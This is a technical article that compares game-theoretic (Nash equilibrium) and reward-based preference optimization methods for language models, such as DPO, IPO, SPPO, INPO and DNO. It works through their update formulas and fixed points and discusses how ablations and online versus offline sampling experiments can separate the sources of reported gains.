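# Designing ablations that separate game-theoretic objectives from iterative training in preference optimization

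## What changes at once when a self-play method replaces a standard one?

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training in which developers collect judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The older methods assume that every response has a score and train the model towards high scores. Since 2023, another family of methods has treated the task as a game between two models and looked for its Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. These game-based methods usually outperform the older ones in published evaluations. But they also tend to use different training data, more rounds of training, a different loss function and sometimes a different source of labels, so better results do not by themselves show that the game-theoretic objective caused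 the improvement.

### Scores and DPO

In this field a language model is a policy: a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The preference oracle is whatever determines which of two responses is better, be it a person, a trained model or a formula. To turn its verdicts into a training target, most methods adopt the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r and lets the chance of winning depend only on the difference between scores:

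P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the formula follows if a judge perceives each score with independent random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the higher perceived score.

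Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the policy to maximise the average reward minus β times the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage. This KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the policy's own probabilities as an implicit score, β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where π_ref is the reference policy. For a winning response y⁺ and a losing response y⁻ the loss is

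L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

Before training, the two policies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the winner's log-probability by 2 and lowers the loser's by 3, the bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.47. In its original form, DPO runs on a dataset that exists before training starts, and its reference policy never changes.

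### Cyclic preferences and the preference game

Scores put all responses in a single order, but people's combined preferences do not always fit one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks C above A above B, another B above C above A, and the last A above B above C. Each person is consistent, but in their pooled votes A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. No scores can reproduce these cyclic preferences, since A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. If the sample of voters is slightly uneven, one response scores slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the score will always give that response, even though another response beats it by a wide margin.

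The preference game doesn't use scores. Each player chooses a policy and receives its win rate against the other player's policy. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the example, it answers A, B or C with probability one third each. An opponent who always answers A wins half the time against A, two thirds of the time against B and one third of the time against C, which averages to one half. An opponent who always answers B, or always answers C, also wins half the time.

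The idea is older than language models. Social choice theorists knew the solution as the minimax winner, and Dudík and colleagues studied it as the von Neumann winner for learning from comparisons in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). Munos and colleagues applied it to language models in a paper first circulated in 2023. They trained a preference model that reads both responses together, added a KL penalty for each player, and searched for the Nash policy of the resulting game. With the penalty, the guarantee of winning half the time holds only approximately. They also ran an RLHF baseline on text summarisation, but warned that a fair comparison was difficult because one method learned from a preference model and the other from a reward model, and the two models might differ in quality.

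Whether cycles matter in practice is less clear than the example suggests. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that observed them in human preference data, while Munos and colleagues treat cycles within a single person's preferences as a long-running research question and rely on the cycles that can arise when many people's preferences are pooled. The answer affects whether the two objectives lead to different policies. A Condorcet winner is a response that wins more than half the time against every other. If one exists, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives that response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the top-scoring response is always a Condorcet winner. So when a reward function explains the preferences, both objectives lead to the same policy, as Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from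 Human Feedback*.

Maximizing win rate and maximizing average score can favor different policies when the choice of policy is constrained. Munos and colleagues construct a Bradley-Terry example where this happens, but the policy with the best win rate beats the policy with the best average score only 50 times in 99. The game-theoretic objective is therefore not the first explanation to check when a game-based method gains ten points on data with few preference cycles.

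### Rounds of training, and self-play

Methods also differ in where their responses come from. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes three regimes. Offline training uses a fixed dataset and never samples from the policy. Fully online training samples responses from the latest policy, updates on them immediately, then discards them. Iterative training falls in between. The policy responds to a large batch of prompts, the oracle labels the responses, the policy trains on the whole batch, and the next round starts from the updated policy. Responses sampled from the policy being trained are called on-policy data.

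Self-play means training a policy on comparisons with responses from itself or a recent copy of itself. It suits the preference game because the game is symmetric. Swamy and colleagues proved that a single policy can learn against its own past versions instead of a separately trained opponent, although their guarantee covers the average of the policies produced during training. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical method, SPPO. In each of three rounds, the current policy writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. A small preference model compares the responses, the loss uses the resulting win rates, and the updated policy becomes the opponent for the next round.

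Apart from the loss, none of these changes requires a game. Iterative DPO uses the same routine of sampling, labelling and training, with the DPO loss. Rosset and colleagues derived DNO to solve the preference game, but the version they ran on language models also uses the DPO loss on newly sampled pairs. Wu and colleagues call that version essentially the same as iterative DPO. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), who re-implemented it in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, agree, and say the two differ in how the training pairs are built.

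### What a headline comparison mixes together

In DNO's main comparison with offline DPO, the loss was the only large component that stayed the same. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter DNO model won 25.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. Offline DPO from the same starting model won 18.2%. DNO trained on its own samples and GPT-4 Turbo's answers, while offline DPO trained on existing responses from other models. DNO scored candidates on a six-point scale, kept pairs with a wide margin and replayed some pairs from earlier rounds, whereas the offline run filtered a ready-made dataset by scores out of ten. DNO also updated its reference policy each round. Rosset and colleagues present the result as evidence for on-policy data. DNO's answers were also longer, and a statistical correction for length reduces its lead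 from 6.8 points to 3.1.

The table lists what commonly changes when a self-play method takes the place of a standard one.

| Factor | Common in the standard baseline | Common in the self-play method |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Highest expected score | Nash policy |
| Loss | DPO loss | Squared error on win rates, or the DPO loss |
| Training data | Fixed set, often from other models | On-policy data, new in each round |
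| Pair construction | Pairs as the dataset supplies them | Best and worst of several samples, sometimes with a stronger model's answer |
| Reference policy | Starting model throughout | Latest policy, starting model, or both |
| Preference oracle | Human labels or a Bradley-Terry reward model | Pairwise preference model or a strong language model |
| Tuning and budget | Brief search, or settings from earlier work | Search over settings and checkpoints |

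The objective and the loss need separate rows. The objective fixes which policy would be ideal, and the loss is the formula that training minimises. Wu and colleagues matched their iterative baselines to SPPO in everything but the loss and the settings tuned for it. One baseline used IPO, which replaces DPO's logarithm with a squared error. After three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-controlled win rate was 28.5% for SPPO, 22.3% for iterative DPO and 20.1% for iterative IPO. By their account, iterative IPO and SPPO are both designed to find the Nash policy, so having a game objective cannot explain the difference between those two. Wu and colleagues credit the shape of SPPO's loss, which sets separate targets for the probabilities of the winning and losing responses, whereas DPO and IPO control only the gap between them.

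Tuning may be an important difference, because a method can perform much worse as another team's baseline than it did in its original paper. SPPO improved in every round for Wu and colleagues. When Tsai and colleagues ran it on other base models, searching only over learning rates, it finished below the model it started from, and they reasonably drew no conclusion about the method. *S-SPPO* (2026), which proposes a modified version, also reports that a Llama-3 model's score on the ten-point MT-Bench fell from 8.01 to 7.93 with ordinary SPPO.

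### What an ablation can establish

An ablation removes or swaps one component of a method and keeps the rest fixed. If the score falls, that component contributed something with that model, data and judge. The result may not hold when the other components differ, because components can interact.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide the numbers to see this in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with iterative DPO and with their own game-based method, INPO, using each method with two oracles: a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

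| | Reward model | Preference model | Gain from the preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 28.5 | 0.2 |
| INPO | 37.6 | 42.6 | 5.0 |
| Gain from INPO | 9.3 | 14.1 | |

Going from the top left to the bottom right gains 14.3 points. Someone who starts from iterative DPO and changes one thing at a time finds 0.2 points for the oracle and 9.3 for the method, which leaves 4.8 points unexplained. Someone who starts from the full INPO recipe and takes one thing away at a time finds 5.0 and 14.1, which adds up to more than the whole improvement. Neither has made a mistake. The missing 4.8 points are the interaction,

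42.6 − 37.6 − 28.5 + 28.3 = 4.8,

and they belong to the combination. Averaging over the two orders would give the oracle 2.6 points and the method 11.7, but that is a bookkeeping convention. Only all four runs reveal the interaction, and even then it may be noise. If each of the 805 verdicts were an independent win or loss, the standard error of that sum would be about 3.3 points, before counting any variation between training runs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problems, the same four models give an interaction of −2.3, so there the preference model helped iterative DPO more than it helped INPO.

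Even the row labelled INPO combines several factors from the table. INPO has its own objective and its own loss, which keeps the new policy close to both the starting model and the latest one. Separating these factors takes more runs. Each two-option factor doubles the number of combinations, so seven factors make 128.

Some of those combinations are impossible. Self-play needs responses from the current policy, so in its pure form it can't run on a dataset collected in advance. The reverse combination, a standard loss with new samples in every round, is easy to run. The most direct way to measure the effect of the game objective is therefore to compare methods that already train iteratively, with iterative DPO as the baseline.

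## Where do the game-theoretic and reward-based updates differ?

Iterative DPO is a fair baseline only if we know how its update differs from the game-based ones. Writing the updates in the same notation shows that they share most of their parts and that some of their differences are unrelated to game theory.

### One template for a round of training

Each round starts from a current policy π_t. Let P(y beats π_t) be the average chance that response y beats a response sampled from π_t for the same prompt. The formulas below leave out the prompt x, because the argument runs separately for each one. INPO's ideal next policy is the π that maximises

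E_π[P(y beats π_t)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (η − τ) KL(π ‖ π_t).

The first term rewards beating the current policy. The second, with strength τ, is the KL penalty for leaving the starting model, and the third keeps each step small. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

η log π(y) = P(y beats π_t) + τ log π_ref(y) + (η − τ) log π_t(y) + constant.

Dividing by η and exponentiating gives the update:

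π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(P(y beats π_t)/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · π_t(y)^(1−τ/η).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the constant chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula from online mirror descent, a standard algorithm for learning in repeated games.

To cover other methods, replace the win rate with a general score s_t(y):

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(s_t(y)/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · π_t(y)^(1−τ/η).

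If τ = η, the current policy drops out of the update and the new policy is a reweighted version of the starting model. With a reward R(y) as the score, this is the known solution of the RLHF problem, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. If τ = 0, the starting model drops out and each round multiplies the current policy by exp(s_t(y)/η), a rule called multiplicative weights in game theory. INPO sets τ to one third of η, so its update uses both the current policy and the starting model.

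### How a squared loss learns a win rate

Nobody can compute the constant in the update, since it sums over every possible response. INPO compares two responses so that the constant cancels. Define

h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − (τ/η) log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] − (1 − τ/η) log[π_t(y)/π_t(y′)].

For the ideal next policy, h(y, y′) equals the difference between the two win rates against π_t, divided by η. Estimating those win rates would take many comparisons per response, so INPO uses single verdicts. It samples two responses from π_t, the oracle picks the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻, and the loss is

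(h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2η))².

Every pair has the same target here, but the win rates still enter through averaging. If y beats y′ with probability p, the target for h(y, y′) is +1/(2η) when y wins and −1/(2η) when it loses, which averages to (p − ½)/η over many verdicts. Because h(y, y′) is a difference f(y) − f(y′), the fit can't match every pair separately. Least squares instead sets f(y), up to a constant, to the average of (p − ½)/η over all the opponents y′ in the data. If the opponents come from π_t, that average is (P(y beats π_t) − ½)/η, the value required for the update.

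The policy that generates the response pairs determines the opponent. If the pairs came from another policy μ, the same loss would fit win rates against μ. Swapping data between two methods can therefore change the opponent as well as the responses. The derivation also requires two independent draws from π_t, but the INPO experiments trained on the best and worst of eight samples, so they match the theory only approximately.

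With τ = 0, h loses its π_ref term and the loss becomes

( log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − log[π_t(y⁺)/π_t(y⁻)] − 1/(2η) )².

This is the IPO loss with π_t as its reference policy, so INPO without the KL penalty is iterative IPO with the reference updated each round. Zhang and colleagues ran this case as an ablation, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell by between one and about two points. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) draws the same equivalence and treats IPO, INPO and SPPO as different ways of computing one kind of step. Sampling each round's pairs from the latest policy turns IPO from an offline method into a game-based one.

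### SPPO, DNO and an optimistic variant

SPPO uses the τ = 0 update, but it approximates the constant instead of cancelling it. Its loss applies to one response at a time:

( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − (P̂(y beats π_t) − ½)/η )².

Here P̂ is a win rate estimated from a few samples, and η is the inverse of the symbol Wu and colleagues use. The ½ replaces the true constant, which is at least ½, so the target probabilities usually add up to more than one and the fitted policy can't match them all.

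Wu and colleagues also write out their loss for a single labelled pair. Let a be the winner's log-ratio log[π(y⁺)/π_t(y⁺)] multiplied by η, and b the same quantity for the loser. The DPO loss is −log σ(a − b), the IPO loss is (a − b − 1)², and the SPPO loss is (a − ½)² + (b + ½)². A little algebra splits the last one:

(a − ½)² + (b + ½)² = ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)².

The first part is half the IPO loss. The second part penalises the policy when the probabilities of the winner and the loser rise or fall together. It doesn't involve an opponent, so a reward-based method could also include it. SPPO's lead of 8.4 points over iterative IPO in Wu and colleagues' experiment can only come from this second part, from using graded win rates instead of single verdicts, from tuning or from chance.

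DNO also starts from the τ = 0 update. In its theoretical version, training fits σ of the policy's log-ratio gap to σ(P(y beats π_t) − P(y′ beats π_t)), where σ is the logistic function. Since σ appears on both sides, a perfect fit reproduces the win-rate gap. Rosset and colleagues considered exact win rates unrealistic to obtain, so their practical version sets the target to 1 and keeps only pairs with a large margin. This approximation is rough because two win rates differ by at most 1 and σ(1) is only 0.73, so they rescale η to compensate. With the target set to 1, the loss is the DPO loss with π_t as the reference, and the method is iterative DPO.

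One method has a component that makes sense only in a game. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, use the previous round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. Combining their two update steps puts the method into the template with τ = 0 and the score

s_t(y) = 2 P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_{t−1}).

This score is twice a response's result against the latest policy minus its result against the previous one, so if the response improved between the two, the score extrapolates that trend. With a fixed reward R, both results equal R, so the score is 2R − R = R and the method is the same as the ordinary update.

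The table puts the methods side by side. For the DPO rows it anticipates a result derived further down.

| Method | Score | Reference policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Bradley-Terry score fitted once | Starting model | Logistic, on the gap |
| Offline IPO | Win rate against a fixed policy | Starting model | Squared, on the gap |
| INPO | Win rate against π_t | Starting model and π_t | Squared, on the gap |
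| Iterative IPO | Win rate against π_t | π_t | Squared, on the gap |
| SPPO | Win rate against π_t | π_t | Squared, on each response |
| DNO in theory | Win rate against π_t | π_t | Logistic, with graded targets |
| DNO in practice | Bradley-Terry score refitted every round | π_t | Logistic, on the gap |
| Iterative DPO | Bradley-Terry score refitted every round | Starting model or π_t | Logistic, on the gap |

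### Where the updates come to rest

An update has reached a fixed point when another round leaves the policy unchanged. Put π* in place of both π_t and π_{t+1} in the INPO formula. Part of π* cancels, and so does η:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*)/τ).

The same steps with a reward as the score give

π_R(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/τ).

The second formula can be evaluated directly if R is known, but the first has π* on both sides. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes solving it by inserting a policy on the right, computing the left, and repeating. This procedure is the template with τ = η, and it converged in the paper's experiments. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a greedy update can be unstable in general, which is why INPO also penalises distance from π_t.

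Suppose the oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model with reward R. The win rate of a response y against π* is the average of σ(R(y) − R(y′)) over responses y′ sampled from π*. This average rises with R(y), so both fixed points rank responses in the same order by how much they raise or lower each one's probability relative to the reference policy, but the sizes of these changes differ.

Two responses are enough to see the size of the difference. Let the first beat the second with probability p. The gap between their win rates is p − ½, whatever policy they play against, and the gap between their rewards is log[p/(1 − p)]. At τ = 1, these are the amounts that each fixed point adds to the log-odds of the first response:

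| Chance that the first response wins | Game | Reward maximisation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 4.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 9.4 |

In the third row, the reference policy gives both responses equally often. At τ = 1, the game's solution gives the better response 60% of the time, and reward maximisation gives it 90% of the time. In direct comparisons, the reward-maximising policy wins 62% of the time, 12 points above an even split. This advantage comes entirely from the strength of the penalty, because reward maximisation with τ = 5.5 gives the same policy as the game with τ = 1. Someone who ran both methods only at τ = 1 might wrongly conclude that the reward objective is much better.

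Under a Bradley-Terry oracle, the ratio of reward differences to win-rate differences never falls below four, because the slope of the logistic function is at most one quarter. The ratio stays fairly constant when the responses are close in quality. With three responses that score 2, 1 and 0 and a uniform reference policy, the game at τ = 1 produces them 40%, 33% and 27% of the time. Reward maximisation at τ = 4.9 gives the same percentages after rounding. The two methods no longer match when scores are far apart. If a policy mostly gives responses with score 0, then responses with scores of 5 and 10 both beat it more than 99% of the time. Their win rates barely differ but their rewards differ by 5, so no single value of τ makes reward maximisation match the game.

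In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello, Guo and colleagues proved that with two responses, the solution of the regularised game is a stationary point of online DPO only if p is one half. This is because win-rate gaps and reward gaps agree only at zero, as the table shows. They also proved that under the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO. They conclude that online DPO and online IPO are different objectives in the two-response case. This is true at equal τ, but with two responses the difference disappears once each method has its own τ.

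Researchers usually tune these values separately. Liu and colleagues found that DPO worked best with a penalty of 0.01 and IPO with anything from 0.002 to 0.01, a range compatible with a factor of four or five but too wide to confirm it. Short training runs also stop some distance from the fixed points, so two methods with the same fixed point can still differ when training ends. At INPO's published settings, τ is about 0.0017, so a ten-point lead in win rate would eventually multiply a response's odds by e^60. Three rounds of fine-tuning may well stop long before that.

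As τ shrinks to zero, the difference in sharpness matters less and less, because both policies settle on the response with the highest reward.

### Why iterative DPO follows win rates

DPO's derivation assumes that preferences come from a fixed reward. But in iterative DPO, each round's labels compare responses from the latest policy. In one of the simplest and most widely used versions, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes, a language model or a classifier supplies new labels for every batch. This labeler may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, so what score does a Bradley-Terry model learn from its labels?

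Draw both responses of each pair independently from π_t, and let the oracle prefer y to y′ with probability P(y beats y′). With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the scores r that maximise

Σ_y Σ_y′ π_t(y) π_t(y′) P(y beats y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the score of one response y, this first-order condition is

Σ_y′ π_t(y′) [P(y beats y′) − σ(r(y) − r(y′))] = 0.

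Moving the second part to the other side gives

P(y beats π_t) = Σ_y′ π_t(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The left side is the response's actual win rate against π_t. The right side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts, which is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response y. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher win rate against π_t, even if the preferences contain many cycles.

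DPO fits this same model, with the policy's own log-ratios as scores. If the policy is flexible enough, one round of iterative DPO therefore gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(r_t(y)/β),

where π_old is the starting model or π_t, depending on the version, and r_t is an increasing function of the win rate against π_t. That is the template again. Compared with iterative IPO, iterative DPO with a moving reference uses the same opponent and the same ranking, and only stretches the spacing between scores.

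The similarity extends to the solution. Iterative DPO with a moving reference was derived from reward maximisation, yet any Nash policy of the game without a KL penalty is a fixed point of it. If π_t is such a policy, every response it gives must win exactly half the time against it. Equal scores then satisfy the first-order condition, so r_t is constant and the update leaves the policy unchanged.

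Training may not reach the Nash policy. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on a game with three responses, in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The Nash policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. They started training from a policy with probabilities 20%, 50% and 30%. Against that policy, a wins 39% of the time, b wins 46% and c wins 64%, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks c first. But once the policy gives c nearly always, the win rates are about 80% for a, 10% for b and 50% for c, and the next fit ranks a first. Iterative DPO cycled through the responses, with a nearly deterministic policy at each stage. Iterative IPO and SPPO also cycled. A method that maximised one fixed reward could not have cycled this way, because the response with the highest reward would never change.

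When the oracle does follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fit recovers the true reward R in every round, whatever policy supplied the pairs. New samples improve the estimate without changing its target. The ideal policy still depends on the reference. If the reference is fixed at the starting model, every round has the same ideal policy, π_ref · exp(R/β). If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the exponents add up, and the ideal policy after t rounds is π_ref · exp(tR/β). Three rounds at β = 0.1 then have the same ideal policy as a single round at β ≈ 0.033.

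The argument assumes independent draws from π_t, which doesn't hold when pairs are made from the best and worst of several samples. It also assumes that the model can adjust the probability of each response independently, which a real language model can't do. Finally, it needs some noise in the labels. If the oracle always picks the response with the higher reward, no finite scores maximise the likelihood, and the outcome depends on when training stops. Even so, the direction of the result is clear enough that iterative DPO shouldn't count as a control without a game.

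### What a control without a game requires

Removing the game requires scoring each response in a way that does not depend on the current policy. There are two obvious ways to do this, and each introduces a complication.

One ablation fixes the opponent. In every round, the current policy generates new responses, but the oracle compares them with responses from a frozen policy μ, usually the starting model. The score P(y beats μ) is then an ordinary reward that stays the same throughout training. In the three-response game, training against the frozen starting mixture would keep favouring response c, even though a policy that always gives c loses to response a 80% of the time. The fixed-opponent run still uses fresh samples and oracle queries, so it isolates the effect of the moving opponent quite well.

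The weakness of a frozen opponent is that it becomes too easy to beat. Under a Bradley-Terry oracle, if the policy's typical response scores 4 points above the opponent's, it wins 98.2% of the time, and a response one point better wins 99.3%. Against an equal opponent, the same improvement would raise the win rate from 50% to 73%. The gain against the frozen opponent is about twenty times smaller, and noisy labels could easily hide it. A game-based method might therefore perform better because its opponent keeps the comparisons informative. That would be a real advantage of self-play, but it would also appear with perfectly transitive preferences, and it would not be evidence that the Nash policy is a better goal. Freezing a stronger policy as the opponent reduces the problem.

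The other way is to hold the reward fixed by fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model once and using its scores in every round. Wu and colleagues describe an existing method, REBEL, that uses a squared loss to fit differences in log-ratios to differences in reward. Apart from the score, this closely matches iterative IPO. But Rosset and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to early responses can become less accurate as the policy changes. If the fixed-reward run loses, poor labels in the later rounds may be the cause.

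How the reward enters the loss also matters. A common shortcut is to have a fixed reward model pick the winner of each new pair and then discard the scores. With random pairs and a squared loss, the policy then learns each response's percentile among the current samples, meaning the share of π_t's responses it would beat. The ranking stays fixed, so preferences can't cycle, but the percentiles and the gaps between them still depend on the opponent, π_t, and change as the policy improves. INPO's reward-model runs, in the previous section's comparison of two methods and two oracles, combine a fixed reward with an opponent-dependent target in this way.

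### What the proof of equivalent objectives covers

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, goes further and argues that several game-based methods have the same objective as DPO. The analysis starts from the margin, the difference between the policy's scores for the winner and the loser. Many losses modify a basic margin in three ways: they add a term for each response, multiply by a weight, or apply a function such as the logistic. Gaikwad proves that a method has a unique standard form if it meets three conditions:

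- The added terms are differences between scores of single responses.
- The weight depends only on the prompt.
- The function never reverses the order of margins.

Two such methods are equivalent, meaning they order responses the same way, if their standard forms match. Of the 33 methods analyzed, 25 meet the conditions and reduce to 14 distinct forms. DPO shares its form with nine others, including SPPO, INPO, DNO and Nash-MD (Munos et al.).

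The theorem concerns the loss formula for a given dataset. It does not cover where the pairs come from, which determines the opponent in these methods. Gaikwad also notes that equivalent objectives can produce different gradients and lead training to converge to different parameters.

The classification of the game-based methods is less convincing than the theorem. Gaikwad puts IPO in a different class from DPO because IPO's loss is squared and DPO's is logistic. INPO's published loss is also squared, so by the same rule it belongs with IPO. Gaikwad groups SPPO with DPO only after rewriting SPPO's loss in terms of the margin a − b, but the published loss also contains ½(a + b)², which is not a function of the margin. The paper's claim that switching from DPO to SPPO leaves the optimization target unchanged is therefore too strong for the losses people use.

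Gaikwad's test for cycles, which adds up the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a for any three responses, is more useful here. If the margins are differences between log-ratios of one policy, the sum is always zero, so no loss of this type can represent a preference cycle in a single policy's margins, whatever theory it was derived from. A cycle can influence training only from one round to the next, as the opponent changes and the win rates shift. Eight methods fail Gaikwad's conditions or fall outside their scope, but none does so because its objective is game-theoretic. GRPO, for example, fails because it rescales rewards within each batch. In Gaikwad's example, the margin between responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 is 2.0 in a batch of two and 0.89 in a batch of four.

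### The differences left to test

Four differences remain once the methods are in the same template, and two of them can be tested without reference to game theory. The first is the link function, the rule that turns verdicts into score gaps, which is logistic in DPO and squared in IPO and INPO. Researchers can isolate its effect by keeping INPO's samples, labels and reference policies and replacing its loss with −log σ(η h(y⁺, y⁻)), which is a DPO loss with INPO's mixture of references. Since the two link functions differ in sharpness, each needs its own penalty strength, chosen so that the trained policies are equally far from the starting model. The second difference is SPPO's extra term ½(a + b)², which researchers can test by adding it to iterative DPO or removing it from SPPO.

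The reference policy is adjustable in both game-theoretic and reward-based updates. It is the latest policy when τ = 0 and the starting model when τ = η, and INPO's setting is in between. Comparing INPO with iterative DPO that uses a fixed reference changes both the reference policy and the link function, so a gain could come from either.

The target is the quantity that the policy's log-ratios should match. It can be a reward, a win rate estimated from several comparisons, or the verdict of a single comparison. Switching from single verdicts to estimated win rates changes the amount of noise but keeps the objective game-theoretic, whereas replacing win rates with the values of a fixed reward makes the update reward-based.

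The opponent is the most specific of the four. It can be the latest policy, as in INPO, or a frozen one. Nash-MD uses the same update formula as INPO, except that its opponent is a mixture of the latest policy and the starting model. If the oracle is close to a Bradley-Terry model, changing the opponent should alter only how sharply the policy favours good responses, and adjusting the penalty should remove most of the effect. If the oracle has strong cycles among the responses the policy gives, training against a frozen opponent will lead the policy to favour different responses than training against a moving one, and no penalty strength will remove the difference.

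## How much does fresh sampling improve a model when the loss stays the same?

Game-based methods and iterative DPO both keep training on new responses from the policy itself. Before crediting a gain to a moving opponent, researchers need to know how much the new responses improve the model on their own. They can measure this by keeping the loss fixed and changing only where the training responses come from.

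"Fresh" data can mean data that is newly collected or data generated by the current policy. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first kind online and the second on-policy. For example, answers collected from a stronger model in every round are online but off-policy. Responses sampled once from the starting model are offline, but on-policy for the first training step.

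### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They relabelled four public datasets, covering summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and chatbot comparisons, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label responses newly sampled from the policy. Both therefore started from the same information, but the online runs used less accurate labels.

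Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model, because some runs move further from that model than others. They used the large preference model to judge each policy's responses against those of a fixed strong policy. In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. At equal divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain this advantage, because the offline results pooled a search over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one setting throughout.

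The comparison changes the opponent as well as the samples, because online IPO is game-based and its opponent moves during training. Comparing policies at equal divergence removes most of this effect if preferences are transitive. However, both preference models take two responses as input together, so their preferences could be cyclic, and the game may still have made a small contribution.

### Content or timing?

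Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap. One was that online training does better because it covers a wider variety of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, the replay reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, since the same starting point and batches give the same updates. Losing one or two batches was enough to make the learning curves diverge. In random order, the same pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the chatbot comparisons, where the result came close to the online one. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped beyond some level. So for IPO on most of these tasks, performance depends on when the policy trains on a response as well as which responses it trains on.

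Another possible explanation was that the offline data was of low quality, since weak models may have written it. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated new response pairs with online policies saved after 800 and 4,000 training steps, labeled them with the large preference model, and trained offline on the labeled pairs.

| Who wrote the two responses | Written by the starting model | Result of offline training |
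|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both, approximately | Hard to beat |
| Starting model and step 800 | One | Similar to the original; the better one varies by task |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | Worse, despite the contrast in quality |
| Step 4,000 and step 4,000 | Neither | Barely better than the starting model |

The original dataset counts as on-policy because the starting model came from supervised training on both responses in each pair. The sources that wrote the best responses supplied the least useful training data, probably because a pairwise loss only sets the relative probability of the two responses in a pair. If the policy almost never generates either one, learning which is better teaches it little about the responses it does generate.

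Tang and colleagues present the last row as a case that existing theory gets wrong. According to that theory, offline IPO leads to a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats μ)/β), where μ is the policy that wrote the data, and they read this as an improvement on μ. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes μ can produce every possible response. That is plausible, but the formula also guarantees less improvement than they suggest, because the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Because the ideal policy scores at least as well as μ on the same objective, its win rate against μ is at least ½ − β KL(μ ‖ π_ref). At their usual β of 0.1, this bound falls to zero once μ is 5 units of KL away from the starting model.

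The other three explanations concerned accuracy, the loss and model size. A policy can be used as a classifier by comparing its log-ratios for two responses to predict which is better. Offline policies reached 60 to 70% accuracy on the original pairs and online policies stayed below 50%, even though the online policies wrote better responses. Accuracy on a fixed set of preferences is therefore a poor way to compare training methods, including game-based ones.

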